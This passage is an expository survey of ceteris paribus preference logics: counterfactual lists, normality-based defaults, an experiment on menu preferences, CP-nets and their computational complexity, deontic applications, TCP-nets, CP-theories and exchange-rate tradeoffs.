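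Lewis replied by ranking kinds of similarity, so that an exact match over a large region of space and time counts for more than avoiding a small miracle. Girard and Triplett instead keep Fine's similarity order and add a list of propositions to hold constant. "A miracle prevents the launch" is false in the actual world, so holding it constant rules out the worlds where a miracle prevents the launch. In the nearest remaining world where Nixon presses the button, there is a nuclear holocaust, so the counterfactual is true.

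Von Wright's automatic list does not work here because it would also keep "the missile launches" false, as it is in the actual world. The example then has no world where the button is pressed without a miracle or a launch. With no worlds to check, "there would have been a holocaust" and "there would have been no holocaust" are both true by default. Lewis had noticed the general difficulty, which is that "respects of similarity and difference trade off". In his example, if kangaroos had no tails but their tracks in the sand stayed as they are, something other than tails would have to have made the tracks.

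Girard and Triplett therefore define two relaxed versions, in which worlds should agree with the actual one on as much of Γ as possible:

- *Naive counting* prefers the world that agrees on more formulas in Γ, and uses the original similarity order to break ties.
- *Maximal supersets* prefers one world to another if it agrees on everything in Γ that the other agrees on, and on something more. If each agrees on something that the other doesn't, neither is closer.

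If the list includes both the miracle and the launch, each kind of world matches the actual one on one item. Naive counting breaks the tie in favour of the miracle, so there would have been no holocaust. Under maximal supersets, both kinds of world remain, and neither counterfactual is true. If the list includes only the miracle, there would have been a holocaust under the strict version and both relaxed ones. Girard and Triplett prefer this shorter list because Fine's story is about miracles and because the launch must be free to vary.

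That reason comes from understanding the story, not from the similarity order, as it does in the diner's case. We hold the bottles constant and let the glass vary because the poison was already there when she chose. A similarity rule can help when no outcomes agree on the whole list, but somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list. Naive counting also fails for infinite lists, where "more formulas" has no clear meaning. Girard and Triplett leave that case to future research.

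### Other things being normal

People also use "ceteris paribus" to mean "other things being *normal*". Van Benthem and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers red wine to white unless she is eating fish. She doesn't contradict herself when she orders white with fish, because her preference for red is a general rule about normal conditions, and eating fish is an exception.

If the normal conditions form a short list, the basic logic can express the "other things normal" reading without a new operator. The diner's conditions are that neither bottle is poisoned, so every red outcome that meets them must be at least as good as every white outcome that does. Only the pair in the first row of her table meets these conditions, and she prefers the red.

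Such a list usually doesn't exist, because nobody can name every abnormal circumstance in advance. In 1993 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed a logic based on preferences in the most likely or "normal" worlds. Such models need two rankings of outcomes, one by how good they are and one by how normal they are. To evaluate a preference, one looks at the most normal outcomes in which it could apply. Because poison is rare, these are again the outcomes in the first row.

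Suppose the diner learns that the red bottle is poisoned. The most normal outcomes that fit this information are in the second row, where she prefers white. On this reading, "red is better than white" and "if the red bottle is poisoned, white is better than red" can both be true. Logicians call such reasoning *non-monotonic* because adding a premise can cancel a conclusion.

A preference with other things equal allows no exceptions. If the diner holds the two bottles constant, a single counterexample makes "red over white" false. If she holds the safety of her glass (g) constant, the preference is true and covers every context, including the one in which both bottles are poisoned. The normality reading does not cover that context. Suppose both bottles contain a mild poison and her host insists that she drink something. Her preference with g held constant still implies that the red would be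 no worse than the white, but her preference about normal dinners implies nothing here, so she would have to add another statement about poisoned ones.

Van Benthem and colleagues loosely describe the equality reading as a conjunction of normality readings, each of which treats different circumstances as normal. With a and b held constant, the diner's preference for red has to hold in all four rows. It holds in three and fails in the row where only the red bottle is poisoned. Under the normality reading, it has to hold only in the first row.

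What counts as normal comes from beliefs about the world. At a court where guests often poison the red wine, the most normal outcomes would be in the second row, and someone with the same tastes as the diner would prefer white. Van Benthem and colleagues ask whether this ties preferences to beliefs in general. If a program that advises a user keeps a record of what she prefers under normal conditions, the record can become out of date when her circumstances change, even if her tastes stay the same. A preference with other things equal does not depend on which contexts are common.

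Other things can differ even when both outcomes are normal. If a model picks the normal outcomes for each wine separately, it may compare drinking red wine with beef to drinking white wine with fish, because those are the usual pairings. A resulting preference for red wine would partly be a preference for beef over fish.

In 1994, Doyle and Wellman were still exploring how the two approaches were related. They thought Boutilier's captured the default character of preferences more directly, while theirs could express patterns that hold in all contexts. The choice between them depends on what a statement is for. Someone telling a waiter what she likes doesn't need to mention poison, but the designer of a machine that has to act in unusual situations can't rely on statements that cover only the usual ones.

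### An experiment with menus

Which reading matches the way people's preferences are organised? In 2009, da Silva Neves and Kaci, in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, reported what they called the first empirical comparison. They tested four readings of "I prefer fish to meat":

- *strong*: the absolute reading;
- *ceteris paribus*: a meal with fish is better than a meal with meat if the two have the same wine and dessert;
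- *optimistic*: at least one meal with fish is better than every meal with meat;
- *pessimistic*: at least one meal with meat is worse than every meal with fish.

The optimistic reading comes partly from Boutilier's work. Like the normality reading, it allows a preference to have exceptions, but it compares the best outcomes instead of the most normal ones. The diner with the poisoned bottles prefers red on the optimistic reading, since a safe red is better than any outcome with white. She doesn't prefer red on the pessimistic reading, because her worst outcome with red ties with her worst outcome with white.

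The participants were thirty first-year psychology students at the University of Toulouse-Le Mirail, all native French speakers without training in logic. They ranked eight menus, each combining fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake. They also compared all 28 pairs of menus, as well as fish with meat, white wine with red, and ice cream with cake.

Da Silva Neves and Kaci derived three to seven short statements from each student's answers, such as "red over white" or "fish with white over meat with white". They used an algorithm to turn the statements back into a ranking of the menus under each reading, and compared each ranking with the student's own. The distances below are in rank positions, so a smaller number means a better fit.

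| Reading | Students whose statements became inconsistent | Mean distance for the favourite menu | Mean distance over all ranked menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus | 36.6% | 1.50 | 2.44 |
| Strong | 10% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 0.62 | 2.54 |
| Optimistic | 0% | 0.55 | 2.53 |

For the favourite menu, the pessimistic reading fitted significantly better than the strong reading, which fitted significantly better than the ceteris paribus reading. The optimistic and pessimistic readings did not differ significantly in fit. Da Silva Neves and Kaci concluded that these two readings are psychologically more plausible than the other two.

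The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Da Silva Neves and Kaci write that the distances over all menus broadly confirm the result, but those distances suggest the opposite. The ceteris paribus reading has the smallest distance, and the only significant difference they report, between the strong and pessimistic readings, favours the strong one. The distances differ by at most a tenth of a rank, and this comparison used only 19 students.

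The higher rate of inconsistency on the ceteris paribus reading is also puzzling. By the paper's definitions, any ranking that satisfies a strong preference also satisfies the corresponding ceteris paribus one, because the ceteris paribus reading compares only some of the same pairs. Any set of statements that is consistent on the strong reading must then be consistent on the ceteris paribus reading, so its rate of inconsistency can't be higher. Either the two figures are in the wrong columns or they measure something other than consistency as the paper defines it.

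The method may also favour the optimistic reading. The ceteris paribus reading leaves many pairs of menus unranked, but the comparison needed a complete ranking, so the algorithm filled the gaps by moving each menu as high or as low as the statements allowed. The students' answers therefore tested the reading and the gap-filling rule together. In the paper's worked example, the optimistic and pessimistic rankings have three levels each, while the ceteris paribus rankings have five. With fewer levels, a favourite menu can't end up as far from the top. The optimistic algorithm also puts every menu as high as it can, which helps any favourite rank near the top.

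Da Silva Neves and Kaci considered thirty participants enough for a statistical comparison. They limited their conclusion to familiar domains and did not claim that everyone always prefers in this way. They derived statements such as "I prefer fish to meat" from the students' choices, so the students never said what they meant by them. Because all eight menus were ordinary meals, the experiment could not show whether people mean "other things equal" or "other things normal". Testing that would require some abnormal menus, such as ones with corked red wine or spoiled fish.

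## Conditional preference networks

Someone who prefers red wine to white unless she is eating fish can say what her preference depends on, without listing normal conditions. She prefers red with meat and white with fish, other things being equal in both cases. A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, combines such statements into one description of what a person wants. *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013), which first appeared in 1999, proposed CP-nets for programs that advise ordinary users, for example on which product to buy. Boutilier and colleagues published a longer account in 2004.

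Most people will not rank a thousand outcomes, but they can answer smaller questions. Active Buyer's Guide, a shopping service of the time, asked its customers for unconditional ceteris paribus preferences, and CP-nets extend this approach to conditional ones.

### The graph and its tables

To build a CP-net, a program asks the user two questions about each attribute:

1. Which other attributes affect her preference over its values? These are the attribute's *parents*, and the program draws an arrow from each parent to the attribute.
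2. How does she rank its values for each combination of the parents' values? Her answers form the attribute's *conditional preference table*, which has one row for each combination.

Suppose that a diner prefers meat to fish, whatever she drinks, and that her preference between wines depends on the food.

| Attribute | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| main course | none | meat over fish |
| wine | main course | with meat, red over white |
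| | | with fish, white over red |

For the exact meaning of a row, let X be an attribute, U its parents and Y all the other attributes in the net. If the row for the parents' values u ranks x above x′, then

(x, u, y) ≻ (x′, u, y)

for every combination y of values of the attributes in Y. Each row therefore compares outcomes that differ in X alone. This assumes that once the parents have definite values, her preference over X doesn't depend on any other attribute in the net.

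A ranking of all outcomes *satisfies* the net if it agrees with every such comparison. The net implies that one outcome is better than another if every ranking that satisfies the net puts it higher. If some of these rankings put it higher and others lower, the net leaves the pair unranked.

A CP-net with ten yes-or-no attributes, each with at most two parents, needs no more than 40 table rows in total. Each further parent doubles the number of rows in an attribute's table, so a CP-net is compact only if each preference depends on few other attributes.

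### The order of four dinners

The three rows in the diner's tables give four comparisons:

- With red wine, meat is better than fish.
- With white wine, meat is better than fish.
- With meat, red is better than white.
- With fish, white is better than red.

Start with fish and red wine. Changing the wine to white is an improvement, by the fourth comparison. Changing the fish to meat is another, by the second, and changing the wine back to red is a third. Boutilier and colleagues call each such change an *improving flip*. Together the three flips put all four dinners in order:

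meat and red ≻ meat and white ≻ fish and white ≻ fish and red

In the middle of this order, meat with white wine ranks above fish with white wine. The first dinner has the wrong wine and the second has the less preferred main course, so the wrong wine counts as the smaller fault. Although the diner never said this, it follows from the preference for meat over fish when the wine is the same, which applies even when the wine is white and suits only the fish. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as a general property of CP-nets, in which violating a parent's preference is worse than violating a child's.

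The diner may not have meant this, since she may prefer fish with a suitable wine to meat with an unsuitable one. If so, she prefers fish when the wine is white, and the first row of the table is false for her. She can instead describe the same dinners by the food and whether the wine suits it. If she prefers meat to fish when the match is equally good, and a suitable wine to an unsuitable one with either food, neither attribute needs a parent. This net leaves meat with white and fish with white unranked, so she can prefer the fish without contradicting herself. As with the raincoat, the choice of attributes determines what her statement commits her to.

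### Adding an independent attribute

The dinner can also end with ice cream or cake. The diner prefers ice cream, whatever else she eats and drinks, and the dessert doesn't affect her other preferences, so dessert has no arrows to or from the other attributes. Of the eight possible dinners, the best is meat, red wine and ice cream, and the worst is fish, red wine and cake.

The net doesn't rank these two:

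- meat, red wine and cake
- fish, white wine and ice cream

No improving flip changes ice cream to cake, so no series of improving flips leads from the second dinner to the first. None changes meat to fish either, so no series leads from the first to the second. Either dinner can rank above the other without contradicting what she said. One ranking that satisfies the net puts every dinner with ice cream above every dinner with cake, so the second dinner ranks higher. Another puts every dinner with meat above every dinner with fish, so the first ranks higher.

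Of the 28 pairs of dinners, six are unranked in this way. In each, one dinner has the better combination of food and wine and the other has the better dessert.

### Finding the best outcome

A program can find the best outcome without comparing any dinners, as long as the net is *acyclic*, meaning that the arrows never lead from an attribute back to itself. It goes through the attributes, parents before children, and gives each its best value given the values already chosen. For the diner, it chooses meat, then red wine because she is having meat, then ice cream. Boutilier and colleagues call this a *forward sweep*. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of attributes, while the number of outcomes can double with each new attribute.

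The dinner that the sweep chose is better than every other dinner because any other dinner can be turned into it by a series of improving flips. Each flip changes one attribute to its best value given its parents, in the same order as the sweep.

The same method works if some attributes are already fixed. If the kitchen has only fish, the program sets the main course to fish and chooses white wine and ice cream. Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that displays medical records this way. Their example record has six parts, including a CT image, an X-ray and a doctor's notes, and can be displayed in 432 ways. Using a CP-net supplied by a physician, the program starts by hiding the CT image and showing the X-ray divided into segments. If a reader enlarges one corner of the CT image, the program keeps that choice and sweeps through the other parts again. It then shows the X-ray without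 segments, along with a summary of the notes.

### Comparing two outcomes

A *dominance query* asks whether the net implies that one outcome is better than another. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in an acyclic net the answer is yes exactly when a series of improving flips leads from the second outcome to the first. Finding such a series can be much harder than finding the best outcome.

One of their examples is a dinner with a main course, a soup and a wine:

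- The diner prefers a meat main course to a fish one.
- With a meat main course she prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. With a fish main course she prefers vegetable soup, because she doesn't want fish twice.
- With fish soup she prefers white wine to red. With vegetable soup she prefers red.

Is meat with fish soup and red wine better than fish with fish soup and white wine? The two dinners have the same soup, so one might expect to change only the main course and the wine. But with fish soup, changing white wine to red is never an improvement. The series has to change the soup and later change it back:

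1. Change the soup to vegetable, which is an improvement with a fish main course.
2. Change the wine to red, which is an improvement with vegetable soup.
3. Change the main course to meat.
4. Change the soup back to fish, which is an improvement with a meat main course.

The answer is yes, but all three dinners along the way have a soup that neither of the compared dinners has. In larger nets, a series may have to change the same attribute many times.

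A search can also fail because the program changes the wrong attribute. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, someone prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white shirt if they aren't. A program has to find out whether she prefers a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt to a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Starting from the second outfit, it succeeds if it changes the jacket and then the shirt, but fails if it changes the trousers to black first, because it can never change them back. With more attributes, a program may have to undo many such choices and try others.

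Some applications can avoid dominance queries. A shopping website that lists products in order of preference needs only an order compatible with the net. Boutilier and colleagues give a quick test for whether one outcome may be listed above another. If the two outcomes differ on an attribute but agree on its parents, its parents' parents and so on, and the first has the better value for that attribute, then the net can't imply that the second is better, so the website may list the first one higher. For any two different outcomes, the test permits at least one order. Sorting m outcomes with n attributes this way takes about n × m² steps, or ten million for a thousand products with ten attributes.

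The resulting list orders some outcomes that the user's stated preferences leave unranked. In the three-course example, the net doesn't rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first meal goes against her preferences about soup and wine, and the second goes against only her preference about the main course. The quick test permits only the order with meat first. The added order is harmless if the user reads the list herself, but a program that acts on the list would treat an arbitrary order as her preference.

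### How hard dominance queries are

The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. The following results are for attributes with two values.

| Shape of the graph | Difficulty of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| tree: each attribute has at most one parent | time proportional to n for n attributes |
| polytree: several parents allowed, but no loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows | polynomial time, if the number of parents has a fixed limit |
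| acyclic, with at most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| any acyclic graph | at least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| any graph, including those with cycles | PSPACE-complete |

For trees, Boutilier and colleagues gave a method that works from the bottom up and never has to undo a flip. Its running time grows with the square of the number of attributes, because some queries need a series of flips that long. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) reduced the time to a multiple of the number of attributes. That is too little time to write out the longest series, so the faster method has to show that a series exists without listing every flip.

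For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For dominance, the solution is a series of flips. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) showed that dominance is NP-complete even when no attribute has more than three parents, whereas an earlier proof needed to allow up to six.

In some acyclic nets, even the shortest series is exponentially long, so checking it also takes too long. Boutilier and colleagues therefore left open whether dominance in acyclic nets is in NP, and the question was still open in 2018. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) gives a practical method for acyclic nets that divides a query into smaller queries on parts of the net. For some queries, a single check is enough to answer no.

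*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues 2014, first published in 2008) proved the result for general graphs. The proof uses the fact that improving flips correspond to actions in a planning problem. For example, the row "with fish, white over red" corresponds to an action that changes red wine to white and is possible only when the main course is fish. The worse outcome is the starting state and the better outcome is the goal. Boutilier and colleagues had used this correspondence to turn dominance queries into planning problems. Conversely, Goldsmith and colleagues turned planning problems into dominance queries, which shows that the queries are at least as hard as planning.

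This direction takes more work because a planning action can have several effects, while a flip changes only one attribute. Goldsmith and colleagues split each action into steps with one effect each, and added an attribute that prevents other actions from starting before the last step. They then gave every attribute a partner so that they could fill the gaps in the preference tables without adding new answers to the original query. In the resulting nets, some attributes depend on all the others. A net that a person fills in would probably have a fixed limit on the number of parents, and they left open whether dominance is still PSPACE-complete in that case.

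Dominance queries are hard to avoid when a constraint rules out combinations of values instead of fixing a single attribute. Suppose a restaurant offers only two set menus, meat with red wine and fish with white. The diner prefers the first, but the series of flips that proves it passes through meat with white wine, which the restaurant doesn't offer. Goldsmith and colleagues show that checking whether a permitted outcome is optimal, meaning that no other permitted outcome beats it, is also PSPACE-complete. A different definition requires the series to stay within the permitted outcomes, which makes dominance queries unnecessary. But fish with white wine would then also count as optimal, because no single permitted change improves it.

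### Cycles and ties

Every acyclic net is *consistent*, meaning at least one ranking satisfies it. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by building such a ranking. They take an attribute without parents, group the outcomes by its value, and rank the groups from best value to worst. They then order the outcomes within each group by the remaining attributes in the same way.

If the graph has a cycle, no attribute in the cycle can come first, and the net may or may not be consistent. Goldsmith and colleagues give a consistent example in which a diner prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and prefers red wine with meat and white with fish. Each attribute is therefore a parent of the other. The net ranks meat with red and fish with white above both mismatched dinners, but doesn't rank the two matched dinners against each other. No acyclic net with the same two attributes expresses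 these preferences.

For an inconsistent net, suppose that a couple share a dinner and fill in one table each. The person who chooses the wine wants it to suit the food, and the person who chooses the food wants it to clash with the wine. Start with meat and red wine:

1. With red wine, fish is better than meat, so fish and red is an improvement.
2. With fish, white is better than red, so fish and white is an improvement.
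3. With white wine, meat is better than fish, so meat and white is an improvement.
4. With meat, red is better than white, so meat and red is an improvement.

The series ends where it began, so meat with red wine would have to be better than itself. No ranking satisfies the net, although each table is reasonable on its own. This resembles the game between the diner and the poisoner, in which one of the two always wanted to change something.

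Goldsmith and colleagues prove that deciding whether a net is consistent is also PSPACE-complete. A consistent net always has an outcome that no flip improves. For nets in general, deciding whether such an outcome exists is NP-complete, although checking whether any flip improves a given outcome is easy.

Boutilier and colleagues struggled to find natural examples of cyclic nets, because a cycle implies that all its attributes are equally important. They suggested merging the attributes of a cycle into one. The couple would then have a single attribute with four values, one for each combination of food and wine, and would rank the four combinations together. However, merging makes the tables larger, and some preferences are easier to state as a cycle. On a web page, for example, the best way to show one item may depend on how its neighbours appear, and vice versa.

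Ties can make even an acyclic net inconsistent. Suppose that a diner likes meat and fish equally well, and wants red wine with meat and white with fish. If she enters a tie for the main course in the original table, then:

- meat and red is better than meat and white;
- meat and white ties with fish and white;
- fish and white is better than fish and red;
- fish and red ties with meat and red.

Meat with red wine is again better than itself. The mistake is in the tie. With all else equal, it means that meat and fish are equally good with the same wine, but with red wine she prefers meat. She means that the two are equally good when each has a suitable wine, which she can express by using "the wine suits the food" as the second attribute instead of the wine's colour. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that a tie between two values is safe only if the preferences over the attribute's children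 are the same for both.

### What a CP-net holds constant

In a CP-net, "everything else" means the other attributes in the net. For a dinner of main course, wine and dessert, "meat over fish" implies four comparisons, one for each combination of wine and dessert. "With meat, red over white" implies two, one for each dessert.

As with the missing rain attribute, anything outside the net can differ between the two outcomes being compared. Suppose the diner is allergic to nuts, and tonight the ice cream is pistachio and the cake contains no nuts. A program with the three-attribute net orders the ice cream, because the net ranks it above cake with the same main course and wine, and has no attribute for whether a dessert contains nuts.

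Adding the attribute prevents the wrong conclusion without producing the right one.

| Nuts in the net | Pistachio ice cream compared with nut-free cake |
|---|---|
| not an attribute | the ice cream is better |
| an attribute with no stated preference | unranked |
| an attribute, with "no nuts" over "nuts" | unranked |

In the last row, the ice cream is better as a kind of dessert, and the cake is better because it has no nuts. Neither attribute is a parent of the other, so the net does not rank the pair, as with the main course and the dessert. The diner could merge the two attributes and rank the four combinations herself. This is manageable for one course, but less so if every course may contain nuts. Otherwise she needs to specify that avoiding nuts matters more than the kind of dessert, which ordinary CP-nets cannot express but some extensions can.

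### Rules for when someone breaks a rule

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* uses CP-nets to represent laws and other norms. It treats an obligation as expressing a social preference for compliance over violation, all else being equal. This helps with *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which apply when someone has violated another obligation. A contract, for example, may require delivery by a certain date and a penalty payment if delivery is late.

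The paper's main example is a town of cat lovers with these rules. Dogs are forbidden. A house with a dog should have a fence, and a house without a dog should not. Any fence should be white. People may choose whether to keep a cat.

In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. Every ideal world obeys all the rules, so it has no dogs and therefore no fences. This means there can be no obligation to put up a fence.

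A CP-net can rank the less than ideal worlds as well. The presence of a dog is a parent of the presence of a fence, and the rules about them give this order:

no dog, no fence ≻ no dog, a fence ≻ a dog, a fence ≻ a dog, no fence

This is the same order as for the four dinners, with "no dog" in place of meat and "no fence" in place of red wine. As with the dinners, the order implies a ranking that was never stated, placing a house with a pointless fence above a house with a dog and a proper fence, although the town never decided which is worse.

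The order also depends on the rule against fences at houses without dogs. If the town had only forbidden dogs and required fences for any dogs that people kept anyway, no row would cover fences at houses without dogs. The net would then not rank "no dog, no fence" against "a dog, a fence", which means it would not rank obeying the law against breaking it and making amends. A CP-net therefore needs complete tables to give the result that legislators presumably want, but real laws often don't cover the case in which nobody has broken the first rule.

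The colour of the fence raises a different difficulty, because the paper's net includes impossible outcomes in which there is no fence but the fence is white. A CP-net combines every value of each attribute with every value of the others, so the net's five yes-or-no attributes give 32 outcomes, and eight of them are impossible in this way.

The paper also uses CP-nets to distinguish two kinds of permission. A *strong* permission comes from a rule, such as the one that allows people to have a cat or not, so outcomes that differ only in the presence of a cat rank equally. A *weak* permission is just the absence of a prohibition. No rule mentions bobcats, so outcomes that differ only in the presence of a bobcat are unranked. In the example, a resident called John thinks he may keep a bobcat because nothing forbids it, while the mayor thinks he should have asked first. The net shows that they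 agree on the rules but disagree about what to do when no rule applies.

Representing a strong permission as a tie brings back the problem of the diner who liked meat and fish equally. Suppose the town adds that a house with a cat must have a warning sign and a house without a cat must not. Having a cat and a sign is then better than having a cat but no sign, which ties with having neither. Having neither is better than having a sign but no cat, which ties with having both. Having both is therefore better than itself, so the net is inconsistent, although the rules are easy to follow. Many ordinary laws similarly let people choose whether to do something and attach duties to the choice.

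*Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2022) defines obligation in terms of preference. A statement φ is obligatory if it is possible and is always better than its negation when every basic statement that φ doesn't mention stays the same. Von Wright's 1963 logic holds the same statements fixed. For obligations about a single basic statement or its negation, the paper's logic has an equivalent representation as a CP-net.

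The definition avoids a paradox that the legal theorist Alf Ross described. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it. Loreggia and colleagues rank the four possibilities from best to worst: posting the letter without burning it, doing neither, doing both, and burning it without posting it. Posting is obligatory because it improves the outcome whether or not one burns the letter. "Posting or burning" is not obligatory, because burning the letter without posting it satisfies that condition but is worse than doing neither.

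Another paradox, from James Forrester, is harder to resolve. It involves three statements: you must not kill; if you kill, you must kill gently; and anyone who kills gently kills. In standard deontic logic, these statements contradict each other once someone kills. Loreggia and colleagues make them consistent by leaving out the impossible world in which someone kills gently without killing. But the obligation not to kill only compares worlds that differ in killing alone, and leaving out the impossible world leaves no such world to compare with a gentle killing. The obligation therefore implies only that not killing is better than killing roughly. In the model they use to show consistency, killing gently is exactly as good as not killing.

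A CP-net would keep the impossible world and could use it as an intermediate step. If the net also had a row that ranked "not gently" above "gently" when there is no killing, not killing would rank above killing gently. To get this result, the designer would have to supply a preference about something that cannot happen.

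## When other things cannot stay equal

A ceteris paribus goal ranks two outcomes only when they differ solely in the attribute the goal is about. Most choices also change other attributes, so for most choices these goals don't determine which option is preferred.

### Counting the ranked pairs

Suppose that outcomes have n yes-or-no attributes. There are 2ⁿ outcomes, and each forms a pair with 2ⁿ − 1 others. This counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

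2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1) / 2 = 2ⁿ⁻¹(2ⁿ − 1)

A goal about one of n attributes compares 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs, one for each way of fixing the other n − 1 attributes. This is 1/(2ⁿ − 1) of all pairs.

Now suppose every attribute has its own goal. Outcome x then ranks above a different outcome y if x meets every goal that y meets. For each attribute, this allows three possibilities: both outcomes meet the goal, neither does, or only x does. That gives 3ⁿ ways to choose x and y. In 2ⁿ of them, x and y are the same outcome, so the goals rank 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs.

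| Attributes | Pairs of outcomes | Ranked by one goal | Ranked by a goal for every attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 5 (83%) |
| 3 | 28 | 4 (14%) | 19 (68%) |
| 10 | 523,776 | 512 (1 in 1,023) | 58,025 (11%) |
| 20 | about 550 billion | 524,288 (about 1 in a million) | about 3.5 billion (0.6%) |

For large n, the share in the last column is close to 2 × (3/4)ⁿ, so each added attribute reduces it by about a quarter. Describing the outcomes in more detail therefore leaves a larger share of the pairs unranked, even if every new attribute comes with its own goal.

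The unranked pairs are also the ones people have to think about. Suppose a traveller prefers cheap flights to expensive ones, short journeys to long ones, and her favourite airline to any other. Her goals leave nine of the 28 pairs of flights unranked, and in each of those pairs, each flight has an advantage the other lacks. If she discards every flight that is worse than another available one, her goals don't rank any of the remaining flights against each other.

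She could ignore these pairs if the cheap, short flight with her favourite airline were always available. In *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011) point out that limits on money, time or bandwidth often rule out the best combination, and that customers typically don't know a producer's constraints when they state their preferences. In one of their examples, a man prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers. His only clean clothes are a black velvet jacket, white velvet trousers, a white silk jacket and black silk trousers, and his wife forbids him to mix velvet and silk. Each permitted outfit has only one black garment, so his two goals don't determine which outfit is better.

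### Statements of importance

The man can settle the matter by saying that the jacket is more important to him than the trousers. Brafman and colleagues add such statements to CP-nets and call the result a *TCP-net*, for "tradeoffs-enhanced". Attribute X is more important than attribute Y if

(x, y, w) ≻ (x′, y′, w)

whenever x is better than x′, for any values y and y′ of Y and any combination w of values of the remaining attributes. The remaining attributes stay equal, but two attributes can now vary instead of one.

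If the traveller says that the length of the journey is more important than the airline, a short flight with another airline beats a long one with her favourite at the same price. Together with her three goals, this ranks 22 of the 28 pairs. If she adds that price is more important than length, the number rises to 27. The only open choice is then between these two flights:

- cheap, long, another airline
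- dear, short, favourite airline

*Importance-based Semantics of Polynomial Comparative Preference Inference* (Wilson, 2012) uses weights, which show why the traveller's statements don't settle which of the two flights she prefers. Suppose a low price is worth 4 points to her, a short journey 3 and her favourite airline 2. Price outweighs either of the other attributes alone, but the expensive flight has both and wins by 5 points to 4. If a low price is worth 6 points instead, the cheap flight wins by 6 to 5. Both sets of weights are consistent with everything she said.

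Importance can also depend on circumstances. In another example from Brafman and colleagues, the length of a journey matters more than the airline if the traveller has to give a talk the next day, and less if she doesn't. A TCP-net has a table for such conditions, much like those for conditional preferences. According to *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012), users only have to make the statements, and the program arranges them as a graph.

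Importance statements can contradict each other. If price matters more than length, length more than airline, and airline more than price, then a flight that is only cheap is preferred to one that is only short, which is preferred to one that only has the right airline, which is preferred to the first. Brafman and colleagues prove that a TCP-net is consistent if its dependence and importance arrows form no cycle under any values of the conditioning attributes.

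The definition is demanding when attributes have many values. If the traveller records journeys to the minute, "length is more important than the airline" means that saving one minute justifies switching from the best airline to the worst. Brafman and colleagues suggest merging the two attributes in such cases and ranking their combinations directly. They also exclude statements about more than two attributes, because they think people wouldn't find them natural. But the traveller's open choice needs such a statement, comparing price with length and airline together.

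### Preferences that hold whatever else changes

In 2004 the computer scientist Nic Wilson, in *Extending CP-Nets with Stronger Conditional Preference Statements*, defined *CP-theories*, a logic in which a preference can hold irrespective of certain other attributes, while the rest stay equal. A car buyer might say that if she buys a Toyota, she prefers a hatchback to a saloon, irrespective of the colour. She then prefers a Toyota hatchback in her least favourite colour to a Toyota saloon in her favourite colour, as long as the two have the same price and are the same in every other respect.

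Suppose that a preference about one of n yes-or-no attributes holds irrespective of k others. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ ways to fix the attributes that stay equal, and for each of them the k free attributes can take 2ᵏ combinations of values on either side of the comparison. The statement therefore compares

2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ × 2ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁺ᵏ

pairs. Each attribute that the speaker leaves free doubles the number. If k is 0, this is an ordinary ceteris paribus preference, and if k is n − 1, it is the absolute reading. "Cheap over dear, irrespective of length and airline" compares 16 pairs of flights, including the one that was still open. It also commits the traveller to choosing any cheap flight over any dear one, so she should say it only if no improvement in the other attributes could justify a higher price.

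Wilson reports that CP-theories keep two useful properties of CP-nets. Simple conditions guarantee consistency, and under these conditions a program can generate the best outcomes efficiently.

In his 2012 paper, Wilson keeps the statements unchanged but restricts which rankings the program considers. He calls inference from all the rankings that satisfy the statements "rather weak", because a system that recommends products may be left with a huge number of products that no other product beats. He therefore considers only rankings in which, in any context, some small set of attributes outweighs all the remaining ones together. A program can then compare two outcomes in polynomial time.

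If the small set must be a single attribute, the traveller's two importance statements leave price as the only candidate, so the program infers that she prefers the cheap flight in the open pair. That is correct if a low price is worth 6 points to her, but not if it is worth 4.

### Exchange rates

A traveller might also say that an hour less of travel is worth $50 more for the ticket. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, a doctoral thesis that Jon Doyle co-supervised, interprets such statements as constraints on the slopes of a utility function u. If h is the number of hours saved and m the number of dollars saved, the statement becomes

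∂u/∂h = 50 × ∂u/∂m

Each side contains a partial derivative, the rate at which utility changes with one attribute while the others stay fixed. Economists call the ratio of two such rates a marginal rate of substitution.

If an hour is worth $50 on every flight, a flight that is three hours shorter and $120 more expensive is an improvement, because the time saved is worth $150. A flight that is two hours shorter for the same extra cost is not, because the time saved is worth only $100. Simply ranking time above money, or money above time, could not produce both results.

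People can state exchange rates indirectly, through examples. McGeachie imagines a laptop buyer who prefers a 3 GHz machine at $1,500 to a 3.4 GHz machine at $2,000. The buyer adds that weight matters more than price, and that a 12-inch, 4.5-pound machine at $1,700 is better than a 14-inch, 6-pound one at $1,800. McGeachie's method combines these statements with ordinary ceteris paribus preferences in one utility function.

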